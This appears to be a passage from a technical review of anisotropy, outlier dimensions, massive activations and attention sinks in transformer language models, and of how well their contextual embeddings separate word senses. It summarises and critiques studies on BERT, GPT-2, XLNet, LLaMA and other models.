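The $i$-th term is the contribution of coordinate $i$ to the similarity of $u$ and $v$. Timkey and van Schijndel fed Wikipedia text to the models in sequences of 128 tokens and averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. These averages add up to the average cosine of the pairs, so dividing each one by that total gives the coordinate's share. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

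The table below shows results for the last two layers of each model. XLNet is a transformer trained to predict the words of a text in varying orders. The static word2vec and GloVe vectors have 300 dimensions. The last two columns are from a second test, described later.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Top coordinate's share | r² without top coordinate | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
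| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 11 | 0.696 | 66.6% | 0.591 | 0.319 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
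| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In XLNet's layer 11, a single coordinate accounts for over 99% of the expected cosine similarity between two random tokens. In GPT-2's layer 11, three coordinates together account for 81%, in nearly equal shares.

These shares depend only on the coordinates' means. Let $s_i(u) = u_i / \lVert u \rVert$ be the value of coordinate $i$ after scaling the vector to length 1. For independently drawn tokens, coordinate $i$ contributes the square of its mean, $\bar{s}_i^2$, on average. A coordinate with a mean of zero therefore contributes nothing on average, however much it varies.

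The finding also depends on the choice of axes. Cosine similarity stays the same if the whole space rotates, and any mean offset lies along one direction. If GloVe's vectors were rotated so that one axis pointed along their common direction, that axis would account for about 100% of the anisotropy. A high share therefore doesn't support Timkey and van Schijndel's conclusion that the cone is a less "global" property of the space. The transformers are unusual because their offset lies almost exactly along one of the model's own coordinates.

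Deleting the top five coordinates reduced the average cosine to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. It also changed one of Ethayarajh's main results. In the full space, occurrences of the same word in the upper layers of GPT-2 and XLNet were no more alike than random words. Without the five coordinates, they were clearly more alike than random words in all layers, so the final vectors retain the word's identity.

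### Whether the same pairs still look alike

A high average would do little harm if the rogue dimension had the same value for every token. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore computed the cosine of every pair twice, with and without the top coordinates, and squared the correlation between the two sets of values. This r² is the share of the variation in the full cosines that the remaining coordinates explain.

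In BERT's layer 11, r² was 0.046 after they deleted one coordinate. The other 767 coordinates thus explain less than 5% of the variation in cosine similarity. (The published values for three and five deleted coordinates are identical in every layer of all four transformers, which looks like a copying error, so the values for one are safer to rely on.)

A low r² matters more for comparing senses than a high average cosine does, because it means that the order of the cosines changes. The average cosine doesn't indicate whether r² is low. In their last layers, GPT-2 and XLNet have almost the same average, 0.885 and 0.884, but their r² values are 0.819 and 0.028.

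Splitting the scaled value into its mean and a deviation, $s_i(u) = \bar{s}_i + \varepsilon_u$, shows how one coordinate can have so much influence:

$$s_i(u)\, s_i(v) = \bar{s}_i^2 + \bar{s}_i(\varepsilon_u + \varepsilon_v) + \varepsilon_u \varepsilon_v$$

The first term is the same for all pairs. The second is large when either token has an unusually high value, whether or not the other token's value is similar. A large mean therefore magnifies modest variation regardless of how well the two tokens match.

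BERT's layers 2 to 9 seem to be a case of this. Deleting the top coordinate reduced r² for cosines to between 0.22 and 0.58. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the test with Euclidean distance, which cancels any shared mean, and deleted the coordinate with the highest variance. In those layers, r² was at least 0.925, so no single coordinate varies enough to dominate the distances. Most of the distortion in the cosines therefore probably comes from the large mean. In GPT-2's layer 9, by contrast, deleting the few coordinates with the most variance reduced r² for distances to 0.002.

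The test pairs random tokens rather than occurrences of the same word, which limits its value as evidence about word senses. A few unusual tokens can also strongly affect the result. With sequences of 128 tokens, about 1.6% of random pairs include the first token of a sequence. If a rogue dimension shifted the cosine by 0.5 in those pairs alone, it would add as much variance as random shifts of about 0.06 in all pairs.

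### Position, punctuation and frequency

Unusual tokens are involved. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinate in each layer and often found separate peaks for full stops and for tokens at position 0, the start of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two tokens at position 0 was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere.

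*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) found that the size of the values in two outlier coordinates of BERT, 308 and 381, correlated with how often the token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation was far stronger than for random coordinates. It was highest in layers 4 to 6 for coordinate 381 and in the early layers for coordinate 308. Luo and colleagues had instead traced the outliers to the vectors that encode position, and Puccetti and colleagues suggest that both mechanisms may play a role.

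The two explanations, frequency and position, have different consequences for separating word senses. A word's frequency is the same in every occurrence, so a coordinate that tracked only frequency would add the same offset to all of that word's embeddings. A single threshold might still not suit all words, because the offset would differ between frequent and rare ones. Position varies between occurrences of the same word, so a coordinate that tracked it could make a different-sense pair more similar than a same-sense pair.

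Position has its strongest effect at the start of the text, where it hardly matters for separating senses. Few test sentences begin with the ambiguous word, and when one does, GPT-2 has no preceding context to distinguish the word's senses.

### Four corrections, tested against human ratings

Timkey and van Schijndel tried four ways of reducing the influence of rogue dimensions. The first three were standardising the coordinates, subtracting only the mean, and applying Mu and Viswanath's all-but-the-top with seven components removed. The fourth, rank correlation, replaces each vector's coordinates with their ranks, so an extreme value counts only as the highest or lowest rank.

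They then compared the similarities with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs from four standard collections. Standardisation worked best overall and improved the match in every layer except BERT's early ones. Rank correlation improved it in every layer of every model, though often by less.

All-but-the-top usually helped, but the match remained poor in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only the first component worked better for RoBERTa, but removing any number of components didn't help much in GPT-2's last layer. Subtracting the mean helped substantially in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have very high variance that mean subtraction doesn't reduce.

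After correction, the later layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better. Earlier studies had reported that word representations get worse towards the end of a model. For this kind of word similarity, that decline seems to come largely from how similarity was measured.

These results don't test how well the vectors separate word senses, because the ratings are for words without context. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore represented each word by the average of its vectors from 200 to 500 sentences. Averaging removes most of the difference between a word's senses, along with much of the variation due to position. A correction could therefore improve these scores without helping to separate two uses of "bank", or it could help separate them more than the scores suggest.

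### Removing the coordinates from a working model

To find out whether the model uses the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate in one layer to zero and measured how far the predicted probabilities of words moved. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same:

$$I(i, \ell) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[ P(s) \,\Vert\, P(s \mid x_i^{(\ell)} = 0) \right]$$

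Here $s$ is an input and $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is coordinate $i$ in layer $\ell$. The test covered the last four layers of each model, on about 10,000 predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity (the rogue dimensions) changed the predictions very little. In BERT's last layer, the mismatch between a coordinate's influence on cosine similarity and its influence on predictions was smaller. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary coordinates did, but far less than their share of the cosine similarity would suggest.

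In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They selected coordinates by the parameters of LayerNorm, the step at the end of each BERT layer that rescales each vector, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. In BERT's base version, both parameters were consistently extreme for coordinates 308 and 381. Setting both parameters to zero for these two coordinates in all 12 layers changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters.

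Removing BERT's two outlier coordinates raised its loss on masked words (lower is better) from 2.30 to 4.53. Removing RoBERTa's outliers raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Removing random coordinates instead had almost no effect. When BERT was fine-tuned (trained further) to judge whether one sentence follows from another, removing its two outliers lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 56.2%.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how many layers the outliers were removed from. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed them from only BERT's last layer, they saw no real disruption. Removing them from the last two layers raised the loss to 2.67, and the damage grew as earlier layers were included. A coordinate can therefore be essential in earlier layers, while its value in the last layer dominates the cosines between final vectors but has little effect on the prediction. Fine-tuning also repaired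 most of the damage. When they removed the two outliers before fine-tuning, scores on the nine tests fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points.

The outliers' function seems to partly involve attention, the step in which the model passes information between tokens. In BERT, many tokens attend heavily to punctuation and to the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text. Puccetti and colleagues found that removing the outliers eliminated this pattern and made the model predict frequent words too often and rare words too seldom.

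Puccetti and colleagues then trained three small versions of BERT to test whether token frequency is the cause. Removing the worst outlier from the first model, trained on ordinary sentences, reduced accuracy by 12.7 points. For the second model, they replaced half the occurrences of frequent tokens with rare ones, and the loss was only 2.4 points. However, they acknowledge that the scrambled text made this model worse even before the outlier was removed, which could account for some of the difference. The third model was trained with only about a tenth as many separator tokens, which are among the most frequent, yet it lost 31.8 points. If there were a simple link between frequent tokens and damaging outliers, we would not expect this loss to exceed the first model's.

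Some rogue dimensions can also hold information about a task. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five binary sentence-classification tasks, then predicted the answers using only the coordinate with the highest variance and a single threshold. Average accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 79.7% for GPT-2, but from 83.6% to 69.4% for BERT and from 88.2% to 71.2% for RoBERTa.

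The coordinates with the highest variance in GPT-2 before fine-tuning still had the highest variance afterwards, so fine-tuning apparently encoded the answer in coordinates that already had high variance. The experiment shows that deleting a rogue dimension can delete useful information, which is a reason to prefer rescaling it. However, the models were fine-tuned on labelled examples of a task with two answers, which needs only one direction, so the result doesn't establish that the same coordinates distinguish word senses in a model without fine-tuning.

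### Massive activations and attention sinks

Recent decoders show a more extreme form of this. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes individual activations with magnitudes above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median 0.2. That model's massive activations occur in only two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first token, while in some other models they also occur at words such as "and" and "of".

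Massive activations overlap only partly with rogue dimensions. A rogue dimension can have large values for nearly every token, while a massive activation occurs at only a few tokens. In two LLaMA2 models, the dimensions with large values across many tokens were not the ones with massive activations.

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive values at the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, setting them to zero reduced average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average left accuracy at 68.94%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these values but hardly on how they vary between texts.

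Zeroing a coordinate, as the earlier removal experiments did, removes both its mean and its variation. The damage that Kovaleva and colleagues found in BERT may therefore come partly from the loss of a constant, and it is weak evidence about whether the coordinate's variation carries meaning. Setting each coordinate to its mean instead would separate the two effects.

The constants help create attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that a sink contributes nearly the same values to other tokens each time, so it works like a fixed term added to their vectors. When they trained a small GPT-2 with explicit parameters for such a term, it performed as well as one without them and developed no massive activations.

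One huge vector can also make a whole text look anisotropic. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved this for the uncentred share of the top direction, $p_1 = \sigma_1^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $c = M/R$. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others align with the first. Projecting every vector onto the first token's direction gives a total of $M + \alpha R$, and the top direction must capture at least as much:

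$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad p_1 \ge \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

Suppose a text has 1,000 ordinary tokens with vectors of length 1 and a first token with a vector of length 100. Then $c$ is 10 and $p_1$ is at least 0.91, even if the ordinary vectors point evenly in all directions. The average random cosine would barely change, because cosine does not depend on length and the first token appears in few pairs.

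The bound was nearly exact in the middle layers of the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined. When they removed the update that makes the first token's vector so long in LLaMA3 8B, the variation no longer collapsed into one direction and the attention sinks disappeared, though sinks persisted in some other models. Massive activations probably explain much of the middle-layer peak that Razzhigaev and colleagues reported in decoders, provided that their batches included first tokens. If so, the peak is weak evidence about the vectors of ordinary words.

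Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that linear probes for sentence-level tasks worked best in these middle layers. They suggest that compression helps by discarding irrelevant detail. But if the first token produces most of the measured compression, the other tokens' vectors may not be compressed much.

Massive activations can cause mean subtraction to give ordinary tokens a shared offset they didn't have before. In texts of 128 tokens, a value of 2,622 at the first token raises that coordinate's mean to about 20. Subtracting this mean would give every ordinary token a value of about −20, roughly equal in magnitude to the rest of its vector in LLaMA2-7B. Standardisation avoids this because it also divides by the large standard deviation, which leaves a value of only −0.09. Excluding first tokens from the calculation also avoids the problem and is simpler.

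Researchers have not fully settled how massive activations arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, after which their direction stays stable. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they appear once a single input coordinate passes a threshold. It also finds that an assumption behind an earlier explanation held approximately in only one of the six models it examined.

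Massive activations depend more on a word's position than on the word itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that over 98% of the vocabulary produced them at the start of a text in each of seven Llama and Qwen models, but rarely elsewhere. They also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that normalising the output of each part of a layer as well as its input reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The model predicted text slightly better, and attention sinks remained almost as common. Massive activations therefore result from a common design, and a good language model doesn't need them.

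### Is anisotropy an artefact of cosine similarity?

Timkey and van Schijndel call anisotropy "an artifact of cosine similarity's high sensitivity" to a few outlier dimensions. This is fair as a warning against taking a cosine of 0.99 to mean that two words have nearly the same representation. In XLNet, that cosine mostly reflects one of 768 coordinates, which has almost no influence on the final prediction.

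It goes too far as a description of the models, because the large means and variances are properties of the vectors and also affect Euclidean distance and measures of variance. BERT depends on some of these coordinates in its earlier layers, and fine-tuned GPT-2 can store its answers in one of them. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that training amplifies certain directions, which would make anisotropy a result of how models learn.

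Cosine similarity gives a few real features of the vectors far more weight than the model's final prediction does. The harm to word-sense separation depends on how much those features vary between occurrences of the same word, which can't be measured from random pairs of tokens.

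## Tests on sense-labelled text: do different senses lie apart?

Since 2019, researchers have tested embeddings on sense-labelled text without correcting for anisotropy. Comparing raw cosines identifies the right sense clearly more often than always choosing the most frequent sense, even though same-sense and different-sense pairs have similar cosines on average.

### Nearest neighbours against the most frequent sense

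Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, concatenated the vectors from the last four layers of BERT-large. They gave each ambiguous word the sense of the labelled occurrence whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to its own. Loureiro and Jorge (2019), in *Language Modelling Makes Sense*, summed the last four layers instead, and averaged the vectors of all the SemCor occurrences of a sense before comparing. For words without examples in SemCor, their method assigned the most frequent sense.

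The first four rows of the table come from Wiedemann and colleagues, and the last comes from Loureiro and Jorge. The final column gives the net share of the baseline's errors that the nearest-neighbour method avoids.

| Test set | Source of labelled examples | Nearest neighbour | Most frequent sense | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2 | Its own training set, 11 per sense | 76.1 | 54.8 | 47% |
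| Senseval-3 | Its own training set, 33 per sense | 78.6 | 59.0 | 48% |
| SemEval-2007, coarse senses | WordNet definitions, 5 per sense | 81.1 | 70.9 | 35% |
| SemEval-2007, fine senses | SemCor, 7 per sense | 59.8 | 48.4 | 22% |
| Five test sets combined | SemCor | 73.5 | 64.8 | 25% |

Bihani and Rayz describe earlier nearest-neighbour results, including those of Reif and colleagues (2019), as only slightly better than the most-frequent-sense baseline. That description understates the results above, especially where the method had many examples to compare with.

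Raw cosine misses some of the sense information in the vectors. Wiedemann and colleagues list the scores of a system by Vial and colleagues, which fed BERT vectors into a network trained to predict senses. It scored 90.6 on the coarse SemEval test and 71.4 on the fine one, about 10 points more than nearest neighbours on both. The comparison is not exact, because the network also used the vectors of the surrounding words.

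### Scores by layer in five encoders

*How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?* (Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli, 2025) tested every layer of five 12-layer models. Two of them, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3, were trained to spot replaced words instead of filling in masked ones. Teglia and colleagues left out words with a single sense and senses with fewer than five examples in SemCor. They averaged the vectors for each sense over 80% of the data and classified the rest by cosine similarity to those averages.

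| Model | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncased | 46.7 | 69.2 (layer 10) | 67.9 |
| BERT, cased | 41.8 | 69.7 (layer 10) | 68.1 |
| RoBERTa | 49.1 | 69.7 (layer 10) | 65.6 |
| ELECTRA | 48.2 | 70.2 (layer 9) | 67.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 49.0 | 71.1 (layers 7 and 8) | 55.2 |

These scores have no most-frequent-sense baseline, so it is hard to say how good a score of 70 is. The differences between layers are easier to interpret because the test words and their sense frequencies are the same in every layer. The rise of more than 20 points must therefore come from the vectors. DeBERTa-v3's best score hardly changed (70.9) when Teglia and colleagues used exactly five examples per sense, so it doesn't depend on frequent senses having more examples.

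BERT's scores rise until layer 10, although its average random cosine also tends to rise from layer to layer. The BERT layers that separate senses best are therefore among the more anisotropic ones. *LMMS Reloaded*, which extended Loureiro and Jorge's method to 14 model variants, found that a suitable way of combining layers was crucial for using the newer models.

### The case that senses are barely distinguished

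Bihani and Rayz reached a much more negative conclusion with cosines alone. They used five sense-labelled test sets and the 12-layer versions of BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and ELECTRA. For each layer, they computed the average cosine $S$ between occurrences of a word in the same sense and the average $D$ between occurrences in different senses. They subtracted the average random cosine $A$ from both and took the difference as their measure of separation:

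$$\Delta = (S - A) - (D - A) = S - D$$

Each cell below gives $S - A$, with the gap $\Delta$ in brackets.

| Layer | BERT | GPT-2 | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 (0.00) | 0.08 (0.05) | 0.08 (−0.27) | 0.49 (0.11) |
| 3 | 0.62 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.04) | 0.58 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.12) |
| 6 | 0.36 (0.12) | 0.11 (0.06) | 0.23 (0.06) | 0.51 (0.12) |
| 9 | 0.22 (0.09) | 0.11 (0.07) | 0.07 (0.02) | 0.53 (0.13) |
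| 12 | 0.24 (0.09) | 0.00 (0.01) | 0.02 (0.00) | 0.53 (0.13) |

The gap never exceeds 0.13. Bihani and Rayz conclude that the original vectors "do not significantly distinguish between different senses of a given word", although they report no significance test.

This conclusion has a problem because adjusting for anisotropy does not change the gap. The baseline $A$ cancels in the formula, but a mean offset still shrinks the gap to about $1 - A$ times what it would otherwise be. A small gap may therefore mean that the senses are close together, or only that the offset is long.

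BERT's gap in the last layer is nine times GPT-2's (0.09 against 0.01). Timkey and van Schijndel measured average random cosines of 0.370 for BERT and 0.885 for GPT-2 in that layer. Dividing each gap by $1 - A$, where $A$ is the model's average random cosine, gives about 0.14 for BERT and 0.09 for GPT-2. The calculation is rough, because the averages and the gaps come from different text and rounding could put GPT-2's value anywhere between 0.04 and 0.13. Still, it removes most of the apparent difference between the two models.

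The gap between same-sense and different-sense similarity should be judged against the similarity of random words. In GPT-2's layer 9, two occurrences of a word are 0.11 more similar than random words when they share a sense, but only 0.04 more similar when they don't. The similarity of different-sense pairs is therefore closer to that of random words than to that of same-sense pairs. Bihani and Rayz instead took the low same-sense similarity as a sign that GPT-2 captures almost no sense information.

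GPT-2 has another distortion besides compression. Bihani and Rayz also found that its top ten principal components hold up to 97% of the variance, compared with 17% to 24% in BERT. In GPT-2's middle layers, most of that variance is in the first component. A direction that dominant can change the order of cosines, and rescaling the average gap would not correct this.

Bihani and Rayz also conclude that the lower layers retain sense information better, because same-sense similarity falls with depth. In BERT's layer 0, however, this similarity is high only because the model hasn't yet mixed in any context. The gap grows from 0.00 at that layer to 0.12 by layer 6. Teglia and colleagues' scores for BERT also keep rising well beyond the lower layers.

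Some of the figures look wrong. XLNet's gap of −0.27 in layer 0 is hard to explain, because its input table gives a word form the same vector in every sentence. ELECTRA's gap is already 0.11 in layer 0, before the model has used any context, and barely changes in later layers, even though Teglia and colleagues' scores for ELECTRA rise by 22 points between layers 1 and 9. BERT's gap on the same text starts at 0.00, so differences between forms such as "document" and "documents" probably don't explain the layer 0 gaps in the other two models.

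### Where LASeR's improvement comes from

Bihani and Rayz then proposed a remedy called LASeR, short for Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting. It first subtracts the mean and removes the top principal component, as in Mu and Viswanath's method. A second step, retrofitting, moves each vector towards the other vectors with the same sense label. With the weights they chose, an occurrence with $n$ same-sense neighbours $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ moves from $v$ to

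$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{2}\left( v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j \right)$$

Each vector goes halfway to the average of its neighbours. The gap rises to as much as 0.43 in GPT-2 and 0.39 in BERT.

Retrofitting uses the same sense labels as the test, so the improvement it produces is not evidence that isotropy helps. If a sense has only two occurrences, retrofitting moves both to their midpoint and their cosine becomes 1, even if the labels are wrong. Larger groups also contract towards their average, so even random labels would produce some improvement.

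We can't credit the isotropy step without knowing the gap after that step alone. Bihani and Rayz report only that the average cosine between random pairs fell to 0, which mostly follows from subtracting the mean. They acknowledge that the method doesn't yet extend to unseen words, and they leave tests on other tasks to future work.

### How classifiers succeed with a small gap

Teglia and colleagues measured the same two averages in DeBERTa-v3 on SemCor, which makes it possible to compare the gap directly with classification scores.

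| Layer | Same-sense cosine | Different-sense cosine | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 49.0 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 68.6 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 71.1 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 69.6 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 55.2 |

A gap of 0.13, the largest Bihani and Rayz found in any model, corresponds to a score of 71 here. The gap and the score mostly rise and fall together, but a gap of 0.09 or 0.10 corresponds to nearly the same score as one of 0.13, so the absolute size is a poor measure of how well a classifier can do.

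Part of the explanation is that a nearest-neighbour classifier only compares the candidate senses of one word. Anything shared by all of the word's occurrences raises the cosine for every candidate, so it hardly affects the choice. A cosine difference of 0.02 is enough if it usually favours the correct sense. An average gap also does not show how much the individual cosines vary.

Averaging over examples also helps. In the earlier example of two broad clusters, the average gap is only 0.01, and the best threshold on single pairs is right 56% of the time. Comparing each occurrence with the average of 10 examples per sense raises accuracy to about 73%. With 30 examples it rises to 83%, and with 100 to 92%, because random variation cancels out of the averages. Real senses seem to need fewer examples, since five per sense were enough for DeBERTa-v3.

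A linear probe can also give more weight to the directions that distinguish the senses. Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020), in *How does BERT capture semantics?*, trained one on BERT's last layer to separate the two most common senses of "was", "one" and "is". They first reduced the SemCor vectors to their top principal components. The average accuracy was 74% with 10 components, which held 30% of the variance, and 89% with 100 components, which held 85%. The top 10 components therefore contain only part of the sense information that a linear classifier can use.

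Yenicelik and colleagues repeated examples of the rarer sense until both senses had the same number of examples, so always choosing one sense would score 50%. If they did this before splitting the data for cross-validation, copies of the same sentence may have ended up in both the training and test sets, which would make the accuracies too high.

### Similarity falls when senses are mixed

Ethayarajh measured self-similarity without sense labels. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, used sense-labelled sentences from SemCor for 418 ambiguous words. They drew three sets of ten sentences for each word: one with a single sense, one sampled at random, and one balanced over as many senses as possible. The word's most frequent sense made up 71% of the random sets on average and 47% of the balanced ones.

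In every layer of BERT, the average cosine similarity between a word's occurrences was highest in the single-sense sets, lower in the random sets and lowest in the balanced sets. Raw cosines therefore reflect the mixture of senses, at least on average. Neither word frequency nor a mean offset can produce this order, because the same words appear in all three kinds of set.

Another 418 words, each with only one sense, had even higher self-similarity than the single-sense sets. Garí Soler and Apidianaki infer that BERT encodes how many senses a word has, even when all the sentences use the same one. The difference could also arise because a single sense of a common word such as "room" occurs in more varied contexts than a one-sense word such as "hotel". The order largely held when they later controlled for word frequency, but that doesn't necessarily control for variety of context.

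Garí Soler and Apidianaki also tested whether BERT's cosines show which words divide neatly into senses. They used 56 words with ten sentences each, for which annotators had rated how similar the word's meaning was in each pair of sentences. They clustered BERT's vectors by cosine and computed a silhouette score for each word. In layer 10, this score had a rank correlation of 0.69 with how closely the annotators agreed. The same calculation on the human ratings gave 0.80. They chose layer 10 because it did best on these same 56 words, so 0.69 is probably a little high, but cosine similarity clearly reflects, at least in part, how separable a word's senses are.

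In multilingual BERT, the differences between words with few and many senses were smaller, and randomly chosen words were more similar to each other. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that this anisotropy limits how well the model distinguishes meanings. They didn't test this by changing the geometry, and a longer offset alone could explain the smaller differences. They also note that multilingual BERT's vocabulary splits many non-English words arbitrarily.

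A classifier trained on English cosines to tell words with one sense from words with several scored 77% with multilingual BERT, close to the 79% it scored with the English model. This suggests that multilingual BERT's smaller differences were still usable. However, a classifier that used only word frequency also scored 77%, so the test can't settle whether they were.

### Regions without clear clusters

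A clustering algorithm can recover word senses only if they correspond to dense groups or are separated by gaps, whereas a classifier needs only a boundary between them. Yenicelik and colleagues tried five clustering algorithms on BERT's last layer and compared the results with WordNet labels. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups. After 300 rounds of tuning, the best algorithm reached 0.457.

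The clusters for "arms" suggest why the algorithm scored poorly. One contained the weapons sense. Three others contained the arms of a body or a robot, in sentences that Yenicelik and colleagues describe as scared, loving and confident. The algorithm had separated weapons from limbs, but its score fell because it also divided limbs by sentiment. They conclude that senses form regions that run into each other, and that syntax and sentiment also shape the space. This conclusion is compatible with their probe's high accuracy.

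Mosolova and colleagues' clusterings of BERT-large vectors scored lower overall than a baseline that puts all uses of a word in one cluster, but the results differed greatly between parts of speech. With their main clustering algorithm, verbs scored 65.8, about the same as the baseline's 65.7. The algorithm fell furthest below the baseline on adjectives, which tend to have fewer senses, scoring 75.7 against 80.0.

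Adding 150 unlabelled sentences per word from Wikibooks before clustering raised the overall score from 71.1 to 73.6, equal to the baseline, without changing the model or the original vectors. On separate test data, the same method scored 74.0 and the baseline 74.4. The extra sentences helped the clustering algorithm by filling in sparse areas between occurrences.

Asking a language model to group the sentences by sense doesn't necessarily work better. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 66.9 when Mosolova and colleagues tried this. It didn't compare cosines, so at least some of the difficulty lies in deciding how finely to divide a word's meanings.

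### Layer profiles in recent decoders

Most of these tests used BERT or similar encoders, but Ma and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-2 as well as BERT, in English and Chinese. They measured how far apart homonyms were by angle at each layer, correcting for anisotropy. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) report in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* that the best layer depended on the model family. In Llama and Qwen, the separation rose and then fell in the late layers.

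Riviere, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2025), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, used pairs of Spanish sentences that differ little except in the meaning of a noun. They compared cosine distances in several BERT-type models with human ratings of how related the meanings were. Here too, how the distances changed across layers depended on the model's architecture and size.

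*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words (2025)* applied sparse autoencoders to GPT-2. These networks rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of many separate features. Around layer 6, in the middle of the model, the features became better at distinguishing contexts in which a word has different meanings.

The last layer is therefore often a poor choice for distinguishing senses, but a decline in cosine separation doesn't prove that the vectors have lost the sense information. Scott and colleagues found a similar late decline in three decoders, even though the models' predictions for the two senses differed most in the final layers. A later section covers whether the vectors still determine those predictions.

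### Errors with other explanations

Rare senses cause many errors because there are few or no examples of them. SemCor has examples for only 16% of WordNet's senses. Loureiro and Jorge's method scored 68.9 on the combined test sets when it used only these examples and didn't fall back on the most frequent sense. They then built vectors for the missing senses by averaging those of synonyms and broader categories, and the score rose to 73.8. BERT's vectors for the test words were the same in both cases, so anisotropy can't account for the difference.

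Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, reports that even the best commercial large language models, which match specialised systems, still often misclassify less common senses. These models answer in text, by choosing a sense or writing a definition, instead of comparing cosines between embeddings.

Scores also depend on the dictionary and its examples. When Teglia and colleagues repeated their test with the Oxford Dictionary of English and its example sentences, DeBERTa-v3's best score rose from 71 on SemCor to 90. Since the model was the same, its anisotropy is unlikely to explain the lower score. The two datasets have similar numbers of senses per word (2.9 and 2.8), so they rule out finer distinctions as the cause and point to more uniform examples in the Oxford dictionary. But the number of senses doesn't measure how close they are in meaning, so WordNet's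 finer distinctions may still contribute to the difference.

Homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated, avoid most of this problem. According to Teglia and colleagues, *Analyzing Homonymy Disambiguation Capabilities of Pretrained Language Models* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies of up to 95% on homonyms without fine-tuning. The vectors of these pretrained models can clearly separate unrelated meanings. Much of the remaining difficulty concerns related senses, which experts also find hard to distinguish.

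Word form is another influence on similarity. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared four kinds of sentence pair for 407 SemCor words with clearly different senses. The pairs had the same word in the same sense, the same word in different senses, synonyms, or unrelated words. If $M$ is the average similarity of each kind, their measure of the influence of word form is

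$$R_{\mathrm{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different sense}} - M_{\text{synonyms}}}{M_{\text{same word, same sense}} - M_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

A positive value means that sharing a word raises similarity more than sharing a meaning does. The value was positive in all nine models tested, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. It fell with depth, from 0.74 to 0.29 across GPT-2's layers, so meaning gradually gained influence.

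These measurements come from intermediate values inside each layer, not from the contextual embeddings, but they show that word form can affect similarity more than meaning does, even when the vectors don't lie in a narrow cone. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms. It was even lower for unrelated words, so there was hardly any anisotropy by the average-cosine measure.

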